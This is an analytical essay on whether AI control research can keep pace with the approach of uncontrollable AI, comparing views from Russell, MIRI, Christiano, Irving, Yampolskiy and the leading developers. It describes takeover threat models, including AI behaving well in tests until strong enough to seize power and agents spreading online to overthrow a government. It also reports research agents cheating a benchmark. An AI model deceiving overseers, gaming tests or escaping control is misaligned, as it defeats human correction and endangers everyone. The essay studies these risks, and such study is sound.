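# Is There Enough Time to Solve AI Control Before Control Is Lost? The Two Timelines and the Effect of the Race

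## What Russell claimed and what the two timelines are

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how people can keep power over AI systems more capable than themselves. It was a remote question while nobody knew how to build such systems, but companies are now trying hard to build them, so the problem has a deadline. Whether people meet that deadline depends on how soon AI systems could escape human control and how long it will take to learn to prevent that.

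In July 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, compared these two lengths of time in a podcast conversation with Nils Gilman. Nathan Gardels's Noema essay *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes him at length. Russell described a "loss-of-control transition", after which AI systems are capable enough to achieve their objectives, whatever those are, and people "no longer have a say in what happens". He said this change would not be sharp. He also described an earlier transition, "much more difficult to perceive", when "the time it takes to get to that loss-of-control level" becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Russell said most of the people he talks to think that "we have already passed that point". He also said that, because of competition, the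 companies are not really working on control.

Gardels goes further than the Russell passage he quotes. His headline describes AI as already in the loss-of-control transition. In the essay, he writes that AI has, in Russell's view, crossed the threshold researchers long feared, and he opens with that month's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. But in the quoted passage, Russell discusses what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens", and he allows that people might yet "coexist indefinitely and even flourish" with AI systems if designers build safety in from the beginning. He therefore probably doesn't think control is already lost. In his quoted words, the transition that may already have happened is the earlier one. Gardels also overstates Russell's position at the end of the essay, where he credits him with the view that only a disaster can save us,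 although Russell was relaying what the head of an AI company had told him.

Even the more modest claim is a report of opinion. Russell gave no number, named nobody and did not say how he had put the question. He directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which is devoted to this problem, so the people he talks to probably worry about it more than most AI researchers do. His remark is some evidence of what well-informed people believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. To test whether they are right, we first have to say exactly what the two times are.

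### The two times and the gap

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems pursue their own objectives and people can no longer correct or stop them. An AI agent breaking into a computer network is not loss of control if its operators can still shut it down. The control problem, in Russell's broad sense, covers everything needed to prevent loss of control. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) described the problem to a US Senate subcommittee as how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". Because people must maintain power forever, a method that works on one generation of AI systems but fails on the next would not be a solution.

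Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is part of the control problem in this broad sense. In an October 2026 interview with The Information, published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell discussed a model that OpenAI had dropped after it did badly in alignment tests. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called perfect alignment unattainable and regretted having brought the term into use in 2014. He would prefer machines designed to treat human wishes as uncertain and therefore to accept correction. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that the core of the control problem is whether you can turn the machine off. If he is right, people could solve the control problem without achieving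 perfect alignment.

The time to loss of control is the time from now until AI systems capable of causing loss of control exist, on the current course. It ends then even if no such system ever escapes human control, which fits Russell's wording, since he spoke of reaching a "level". The time to solve control is the time from now until there is a method that reliably keeps such systems under human control, at the current level of effort. The gap is the time to loss of control minus the time to solve control. If loss of control is 20 years away and a solution is 15 years away, the gap is five years. If the solution is 25 years away, the gap is minus five years, meaning the solution comes five years too late. Russell's earlier transition is the moment when the gap passes through zero.

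Both definitions assume that people carry on as they are, so a negative gap is a forecast that they could still prove wrong by changing course. Much of the debate concerns what would lengthen or shorten either time. In a race, developers or states set their pace mainly to stay ahead of rivals. AI research automation means using AI systems to develop AI, which may speed up progress. In its extreme form, recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors without human work. Either could bring forward superintelligence, which is AI much better than people at almost every intellectual task. The same abilities might also shorten the time to solve control through automated alignment research, which means using AI systems to do the research needed to align and control AI systems.

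Nobody knows how long either timeline is. The time to loss of control depends partly on ideas that nobody has had yet, which Russell likes to illustrate with a story from nuclear physics that he also told the Senate. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper, went for a walk and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story makes forecasters look slightly worse than they were, since a working reactor took another nine years, but one idea had cut the estimate from never to within a decade. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, recalled that John McCarthy, a pioneer of the field, guessed in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years", and Russell thought this was still true 45 years later.

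The time to solve control has the same weakness, and people also disagree about what would count as a solution. Russell wants mathematical guarantees, while someone who would accept strong experimental evidence will expect to finish sooner. The goal is also hard to specify. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026), the German business newspaper, that safety is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane, which should not touch the ground unless you want it to, but much harder to define for AI systems that people can use in countless ways.

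So "we have already passed that point" can only be a claim about probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time left is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30 years, that the time needed is equally likely to be 5, 15 or 25 years, and that neither affects the other. The middle estimates leave five years to spare. But three of the nine possible pairs leave too little time (10 years left with 15 or 25 needed, and 20 left with 25 needed), so the chance of being too late is one in three. Someone could think there is probably enough time and still find that risk intolerable. In reality the two times affect each other, because more capable AI may bring both the danger and the solution closer, and a serious estimate would have to allow for that.

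### Why the gap can shrink

If researchers work on control at full effort, meaning with all the people, money and computing power that the problem can usefully absorb, each passing year takes a year off both the time left and the work that remains. The time to spare therefore stays the same as the deadline gets closer. If the deadline is 20 years away and the work will take 15 years at full effort, there are five years to spare. After 10 years of full-effort work, the deadline is 10 years away, five years of work remain, and there are still five years to spare.

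The gap therefore shrinks only if effort lags or if the date of loss of control moves closer. (Researchers may also discover that the problem is harder than they thought, but then the gap was always smaller and only the estimate has changed.)

If effort lags at one third of the full level, with the same 20 years left and 15 years of full-effort work to do, each calendar year removes a whole year from the time left but only four months from the work. After *t* years, the time left is 20 − *t*, the work remaining is 15 − *t*/3, and the gap between them is 5 − 2*t*/3, which reaches zero after 7.5 years.

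| Years from now | Time left (years) | Full-effort work remaining (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| 6 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 11 | −3 |

At the crossing, the time left before control is lost and the time needed to solve AI control are both 12.5 years. Russell's earlier transition is so hard to perceive because nothing noticeable happens that day. AI systems that could cause loss of control are still more than a decade off, and control research is further along than it has ever been. A switch to full effort in year three would keep the gap at three years, so the solution would arrive three years early. If the switch came in year ten, with 10 years left and 11 years and eight months of work to do, the solution would arrive 20 months late.

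A jump in the date shrinks the margin faster. Suppose the world makes full effort from the start, and after four years, 16 years are left and 11 years of work remain. Then somebody has a Szilard-like idea that brings the dangerous systems six years closer, leaving 10 years for 11 years of work. Through no fault of the people working on control, a five-year margin has suddenly become a one-year shortfall.

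The table measures the work at full effort, but the time to solve control is defined at current effort. At one third of full effort, 15 years of work takes 45 years, so by that definition the gap in the example is minus 25 years from the first day and stays there as long as effort and the date do not change. The gap at current effort shows whether the solution will arrive in time if nobody changes anything, while the gap at full effort shows whether it still could if everyone switched to full effort today. Russell did not say which he meant. The difference matters because more researchers and money can fix a negative gap at current effort, but if the gap is negative even at full effort, people would have to postpone the dangerous systems or hope that the problem proves easier than it looks. The arithmetic also somewhat overstates the benefit of extra effort, since three times as many researchers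 seldom finish in a third of the time.

### How Russell's view changed

Russell has been thinking about both times for more than 30 years. The first edition of his textbook, in 1994, ended with a chapter on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. He told Handelsblatt that he assumed then that AI systems able to pose any risk were a very long way off, and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks, with real guarantees, once those became visible. He thought the time left was long and the time needed was comfortably shorter. He became less sure of the first assumption during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014. The field still had no plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people in every relevant dimension, but he could see that one might emerge, and he began to work on control.

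In 2018 Russell was still hopeful. He told Martin Ford, in *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL* of Ford's interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, that he was on balance an optimist. Researchers were only scratching the surface of the control problem, he said, but "the first scratching seems to be productive". His example was a result from a simplified mathematical setting, in which a machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has an incentive to let that person switch it off, because the person would do so only to prevent something bad. The incentive fades as the machine grows more certain. When pressed for a date for AGI, Russell said he expected it in his children's lifetime but called a numerical forecast futile. He also thought the market would help. He granted that a race for dominance could push a party to neglect control, but he expected buyers to punish unsafe products. He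 said that one household robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would destroy the industry.

Russell compared the two times plainly a year later, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, he answered the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened worry about superintelligent machines to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The right time to worry, Russell replied, depends on both when a problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed". At that point he was arguing for an early start and did not suggest that it was already too late. He described the risks as "neither minimal nor insuperable".

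As late as 2022 Russell wrote that AGI was not close. In July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he told the Senate that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than they had thought. Geoffrey Hinton, perhaps the most distinguished of them, had shortened his estimate from 30–50 years or more to 5–20 years. Russell himself was more reserved. He thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were probably one piece of the puzzle, but that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. He noted that the models could not deliberate for long because they passed each input through a fixed number of layers before answering. Still, he thought it far better to prepare too early than too late. That December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a Senate forum that going further towards AGI with current levels of safety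 was "an unacceptable risk".

The time needed to solve control had lengthened too, or at least had not shortened as Russell had hoped. His approach starts with machines that pursue an objective and makes them uncertain what it is. Developers instead train language models to imitate people, and he suspected that the models pick up human goals as a result, which nobody can inspect. In his 2024 talk he said that this had made matters worse. His field had made some progress, such as a program that works out what a Minecraft player is trying to build and helps. But a replacement for ChatGPT based on Russell's principles was "still some distance away".

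In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was about a 25 per cent chance that the breakthroughs still needed for AGI would come before the investment bubble burst. In that case, he said, the world would have systems more powerful than people and no solution for controlling them. This estimate is compatible with his remark in July, though the two are in some tension, because it leaves a 75 per cent chance that the boom ends first. A burst bubble would allow more time, but he did not say how much, and the gap would be negative even with decades left if the solution took longer. He may also have changed his view in those months. In January he thought that reasoning models, which search through many possible reasoning steps before they answer, would probably not be enough for AGI. By July Gardels was quoting him as saying that they "in principle, have no formal limits".

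Russell changed his mind most sharply about effort. In 2018 he counted on commercial pressure to keep AI under control. In February 2026, in an interview at a summit in New Delhi, he said he believed that the head of every leading AI company wanted to "disarm", but that none could do it alone because investors would fire them (*AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

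## The view that there is not enough time

Several researchers have argued in public for the view that Russell reported. Most of them believe that people could learn to control superintelligence, but not before somebody builds it. A few believe that nobody could ever learn to control it. The disagreement matters because a long enough delay in building superintelligence would give people time to learn to control it if control is possible, but would only postpone the loss of control if it is not.

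### MIRI's argument that control will come too late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment for two decades, makes the most detailed case for this view. The argument in its August 2025 essay, *The Problem*, has five steps.

MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can add hardware far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain, and AI systems could work on improving themselves. MIRI therefore expects superintelligence soon after human-level AI.

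The second step is that a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently. To finish a long task when unexpected things happen, a system has to keep finding ways around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. This requires no feelings or desires. A person who tries to switch the system off or change its goal is also an obstacle, because almost any goal is less likely to be achieved once nothing is pursuing it.

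Third, MIRI expects the goals to be wrong. Developers train a neural network until it behaves well rather than writing a goal into it, and they cannot check what it has come to pursue. MIRI compares training with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes and produced people who like sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. A trained system could likewise pursue something that leads to good behaviour in training but not later. Tests would not reliably reveal this, because a system may behave differently once it has a chance to take power, and waiting for that chance is an obvious strategy. Developers would therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try", with little time to iterate and no experience of the same problem in weaker systems.

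The fourth step is that failure would kill everyone. A superintelligence with nearly any goal would benefit from having more resources and no rivals, while people use up resources and might build a second superintelligence with different aims. MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do about two centuries of thinking each week, though it admits that experiments would slow them down. The last step is the remedy, a worldwide halt until researchers know how to align superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if there is no aggressive policy response.

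MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and it could easily see alignment taking "multiple generations of researchers". If two generations means 50 years of work, the gap is about minus 30 years even if superintelligence arrives as late as 20 years from now. MIRI does not think money would close the gap. It doubts that a well-funded crash programme could tell a sound solution from a lethal one, because too few experts can judge and too many people have reasons to oversell their own ideas. It also rejects plans to have unaligned AI systems do the work. MIRI therefore claims that the gap is negative even at full effort, which goes further than anything Russell said.

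This view depends heavily on the claim that lessons from weaker systems will fail on the first system strong enough to take over. In the comments under *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that MIRI's case depends on a very fast transition. The critic argued that AI systems about as good as people at software engineering and AI research might exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, and could help the world face superintelligence. The critic estimated that a three-year window like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

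Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered that a slower transition does not remove the leap. He compared it to a city raising a dragon. The city can learn plenty from the baby, but those lessons have to hold on the day the dragon is strong enough to burn the city, whether it took a day or a decade to grow. The critic agreed that people cannot avoid all risk, but asked why they should expect to fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky replied that if two dozen things change between the safe conditions and the dangerous ones, and developers notice 12 of them early and imagine another six, they still miss six. He doubted that even two thirds of the solutions would carry over, and said that two thirds would not be enough.

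The count is only an illustration. A better reason for pessimism, which the critic accepted, is that AI systems may be working against the people who test them. Crash tests are informative because a car does not behave well on the test track in order to reach the road. If an AI system behaves well only because it is still too weak to win, tests mislead people about what they most need to know, which is how it will behave once it is strong enough. So MIRI is right that there is a leap, and its better-informed critics agree. But an estimate above 90 per cent also requires being almost certain that people will fail to make the leap, and the essay relies heavily on analogies to support that. Even readers who share the worry disagree about the remedy. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI’s The Problem* strongly supports preparing an "off switch" for AI development but considers a long halt expensive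 and risky.

### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano is one of the better-informed critics. He heads the Alignment Research Center, led alignment at OpenAI, helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an older exchange quoted under MIRI's essay, he agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but said they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. He is alarmed mostly by the speed of AI progress.

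In November 2026 Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover over that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. The week before, at a lecture series in Toronto, he had put the risk over three years near 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

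Christiano's main short-term worry is that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of improvements during which people would probably lose control of what they were making. He doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for anyone to notice in time. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) retells the scenario with a swarm of AI agents that takes over the company it is inside, spreads across the internet in billions of copies and overthrows the US government.

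If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, Christiano's estimates imply that superintelligence built at full speed would take over in significantly more than 30 per cent of cases. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence assumes that nobody slows down, so the matching takeover risk is his figure for full speed, which is significantly above 10 per cent. Dividing the 10 per cent itself by one in three would give too low a result, because that estimate does not assume that nobody slows down.

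In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves during an intelligence explosion. Several approaches together could have better odds than any one of them. If three approaches each had a 40 per cent chance of working, and their chances were independent, at least one would work 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). But if all three would fail for the same reason, for example because people can no longer judge the work of systems cleverer than themselves, the chance stays at 40 per cent. People would also have to know which approach had worked before they relied on it.

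The premise most open to doubt is the speed. Christiano has become more confident since OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month, and since a finding by the evaluator METR. But skill at mathematics, where a system can check its answers, may not carry over to everything that AI research requires. Other informed people give lower probabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published eleven days later, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Spread evenly over the two years, Erdil's figure is about 10 per cent a year, less than a third of Christiano's, though the comparison is rough because Christiano's figure assumes that nobody slows down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at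 about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano, who spoke as a private citizen, admitted that his view is not widely held, and that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now.

Christiano's answer to doubts about the date is that he does not need to be sure of it. He said the possibility that AI able to overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away is "plausible enough" to make finding out an urgent priority (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even the lower of their two figures leaves the world needing a plan it does not have. But this is a weaker claim about the gap than MIRI's. If there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, there is a two in three chance that it takes longer, and Christiano is not saying that control will come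 too late in all of those cases.

### Irving's coin flip

Geoffrey Irving's main concern is that several basic disputes about AI safety are still open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist at Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. He made the argument in a Time magazine article, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). In it he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, and said that people's actions over the next two to 10 years will decide the outcome. He added that he was "not claiming precision".

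Irving thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, to move between computer systems; persuasion, to get people to act for it; hiding its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many agents (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). He said all four are very close to what companies train for on purpose.

In a June interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving had explained why the disputes are so hard to settle. The leading companies all plan to train good character into their models, have the models help to supervise themselves and watch them closely. Irving thinks this could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. He expects a "phase shift" when models become better than their supervisors. He saw a small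 version of this at DeepMind, where his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, then trained it on poetry as well. It still answered questions politely, but it would also write horribly racist poems. Irving's team could see the failure and change the training, but people might not get that chance if a superintelligence failed in a comparable way.

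The best evidence that such disputes last is Irving's disagreement with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. In 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI, they discussed at blackboards whether a model trained on good behaviour would stay good as it grew more capable. Amodei thought it would, and the two still disagree.

Irving's argument is weak where it claims that nothing will settle these questions in time, because his own organisation, Resolution, exists partly to settle them. It plans scaled-down experiments and mathematical models of problems that arise only above human level, which might show that one family of training methods works and another fails. Irving presumably expects this work to help, but he presents it as a source of partial results. He also told Reed that superintelligence may be only two to three years away, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20. A few partial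 results in three years would not end the argument, so he wants people to slow AI development before they know who is right.

Irving and MIRI agree that time is short but disagree about how much is needed. In August 2026, Irving debated Yudkowsky at a conference where each raised a hand to show disagreement with the other's statements, and a higher hand meant stronger disagreement. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Irving raised his hand high when Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions". If Irving is right, a pause of moderate length might be enough, whereas on MIRI's view it would have to last for decades.

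### What the estimates rest on

| Source | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Human extinction | No aggressive policy response; no date given | Above 90% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within one year | Nobody slows down | About one in three |
| Christiano | AI takeover within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover within three years | Companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
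| Irving | Human extinction from superintelligence | None stated; no date given | About 50% |

All five figures are judgements, not model outputs. Christiano's rely most on measurement, because he cites recent results and trends, but he still had to judge how long those trends will continue. MIRI's figure reflects its confidence in a chain of argument. Irving's comes close to saying that the question is open. MIRI objects to such reasoning on the grounds that not knowing how a lottery will turn out does not make the odds even. Irving has some basis for his figure, but he has not shown why it should be 50 per cent rather than 20 or 80.

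The figures also cover different outcomes and time periods. A takeover need not kill everyone, and a risk over one year will be smaller than a risk with no time limit. Christiano and Irving both worked on safety at OpenAI, so agreement between these researchers is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. The estimates show that people with long experience of the problem, including one on the board that oversees a leading developer, take a negative gap seriously, but they cannot show how large the gap is.

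### The argument that no amount of time is enough

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, spent almost a decade looking for ways to control superintelligence before he decided that there were none. In September 2026 he told Nate Hagens, on the podcast The Great Simplification, that people who hope to control it are trying to build a "perpetual safety machine". Such a machine would have to never make a mistake, however capable the AI became, however often it rewrote itself, and whoever attacked it. He does not believe that complex software can meet this standard. Hagens mentioned that Yampolskiy is often said to put the risk of extinction above 99 per cent. Yampolskiy replied that the figure simply means "impossible", just as anyone would give a perpetual motion machine odds of zero.

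One of his reasons is that nobody can list in advance what might go wrong with a system that invents new physics, whereas a programmer can test flight-scheduling software because its possible errors are predictable. Another is that people cannot read a neural network's decisions from its internal numbers. He also said that confining the system would at best provide more time, because anyone who studies its outputs gives it a way to manipulate them or find a weakness.

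Russell defines the problem as keeping power forever over more powerful entities, which invites this objection. But an imperfect safeguard can last forever if the risk of failure falls fast enough. If the risk of a fatal failure stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent, and over longer periods it falls towards zero. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the chance of never suffering a fatal failure is about 82 per cent. Yampolskiy therefore needs a further premise, that the risk cannot fall fast enough. His reason is that AI systems will keep getting more powerful. Societies survive untrustworthy people because everyone has roughly the same power and many can restrain one, which would not work against something "a million times smarter". This is a good reply if capability keeps growing without limit, but it is less convincing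 if people can hold capability at some level while they improve the safeguards.

The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would break a well-tested law of nature, but no comparably well-tested law rules out AI control. Yampolskiy himself has been less absolute. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* reports his view that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 per cent to maybe 2 per cent.

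Großmann (2026) tries to replace the analogy with proofs in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a November paper from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The paper argues that alignment has no fixed target, because people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself. It also argues that even with a fixed target, nobody could guarantee in general that a system will meet it, and that even aligned systems could do harm together. In one experiment that Großmann cites, Shen and colleagues built teams of agents from models trained to follow the ethical principles of Anthropic's Claude. The teams met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics.

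The proofs support the middle claim. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) showed that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive program, whether it will cause harm. A program could run a calculation and do harm only if the calculation finishes. A perfect detector of harm would therefore reveal which calculations finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that no finite set of observations can, in general, certify a system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs.

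These theorems hold, but they concern all possible programs, and a developer needs a guarantee for only one. It is easy to prove that a program which counts to ten and stops will finish, even though no method can decide this for every program. A developer could look for a design that makes the proof easy. Großmann concedes that the results describe the worst case and that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. He replies that companies release AI into an open world, where a guarantee has to cover rare situations as well as typical ones, and where rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a billion uses and is used ten billion times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

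Most such failures would not be loss of control, because people could still correct the system or turn it off. Großmann doubts that monitoring can reliably catch harm, which does bear on control. But a proof that perfect alignment is impossible does not show that people must lose the power to intervene.

On MIRI's view, perhaps 20 years are left and 50 are needed to solve control, so a 30-year pause would close the gap. If Yampolskiy is right, solving control would take infinite time, so no pause could close it. A pause would still give people extra years of safety, but it would bring them no closer to a solution. Yampolskiy therefore says that "a pause is not enough" and wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with companies still free to build narrow tools such as programs that predict how proteins fold.

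Großmann draws a different lesson and takes no position on a pause. The paper quotes MIRI's demand to stop AI development until somebody has solved alignment, and objects to "until" because Großmann sees safety as work that never ends. Waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures that people need now, such as closer monitoring of deployed systems and institutions better able to absorb the harm those systems do.

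## The view that control can keep up with capability

Many people who expect powerful AI do not think that control will come too late. The leading AI developers hope that AI systems will do much of the control research, so that progress on control speeds up along with capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that control is a single problem that will be solved by a particular date. They expect people to control AI much as they control other technologies, by finding and correcting faults for as long as the technology is in use. If either group is right, people could keep control of AI without the decades-long halt that MIRI's view implies.

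### Why control research may need frontier AI

The developers' hope starts from the claim that alignment research cannot get far ahead of the systems it is meant to align. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race in *Against racing to AGI*, but they give two reasons for this claim. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because it is often hard to tell whether a result from a weak system will hold for a stronger one. Powerful systems can also do research. If most progress in alignment comes from studying powerful systems or from the research they do, slowing AI development also slows alignment research, and the extra time helps little.

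In an essay from a decade ago, which *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) quotes, Christiano warned that people might build AGI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and without learning anything along the way that made alignment easier. He therefore rejected the view that researchers could leave the problem until it arose. The view he rejected still has some merit, since nobody could have studied how a chatbot deceives its users before chatbots existed.

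But even if alignment research depends on frontier systems, speed can still do harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from and use each generation of systems while it is at the frontier. Suppose that five generations separate today's systems from dangerous ones, and that researchers complete two units of alignment work a year. If a new generation arrives every year, they complete ten units before dangerous systems arrive. If one arrives every six months, they complete five. If later generations help more, both totals rise, but researchers on the faster path still get half as much done. The exception is work that they can finish as soon as a new system appears, because more time with that system would add nothing. The need for frontier systems is therefore a good reason not to stop permanently at today's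 systems, but it is a weak argument for developing new ones faster.

### The developers' plans

In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human researcher and use it to align more powerful systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, reportedly without providing the computing power it had promised. OpenAI now has the broader goal of building an automated AI researcher that remains "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", and believes that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. It also wants an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, so that alignment can keep pace. Google DeepMind hopes that AI will improve human oversight of AI, or even make some of that oversight unnecessary. Anthropic says that automating alignment research matters more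 as AI "begins to build itself", because safety research has to keep up. Fortune (2026) reported that some people go further and hope recursive self-improvement will itself produce a breakthrough in alignment, though many safety experts fear such self-improvement.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a plan might work before criticising it. Developers begin with an AI agent that they have good reason to believe is not scheming (secretly pursuing an objective of its own). People and copies of this agent work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, and estimate the probability that it is not scheming either. If that probability is high enough, the successor joins the research on the next generation. People hand over more of the work each time, and eventually the main responsibility for it. Developers hope that if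 every step is small, each generation will be capable enough to align the next.

There is some doubt about how well controlled AI systems are now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he was very worried about later ones. Ten months later, Christiano was less reassuring in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he thought recent incidents had shown that the risk of such training leading agents to undermine human control was no longer just theoretical.

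Christiano's hope that AI systems will solve alignment during an intelligence explosion is close to the developers' plan. A chapter heading in Patel's November interview with him describes the best available plan as "build the plane as we fly it". In Patel's summary, Christiano expects familiar fixes to help for the next few generations of models. These include closing the loopholes that let a model earn reward without doing the task, and building better systems to grade its work. The metaphor fits the period after that, when developers would be relying on AI systems they had not finished aligning.

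The writer Scott Alexander has defended a related plan, in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can and then use their lead to work on safety. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that in practice this is the same as a plan to win the race and dominate everyone else. Whatever the motives behind it, the plan gives AI researchers time for safety work only while the lead lasts.

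### What AI agents have done so far

There was little evidence that AI agents could do alignment research until an experiment in April 2026 provided some. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak language model taught a stronger one, and the researchers measured how much the student outperformed its teacher. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than the teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

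Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days. Each had a vague hint about where to start, a place to run experiments and a forum for sharing results with the others. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

Their methods did less well in other tests. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but the second best made the student worse at coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer every time. Anthropic caught these entries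 and disqualified them.

A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the score to choose what to try next. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and the researchers hid one test for each fault from them. On all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvement also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

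Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each person. The comparison favored the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. In a fairer test, the researchers gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and found that the human ideas made no difference.

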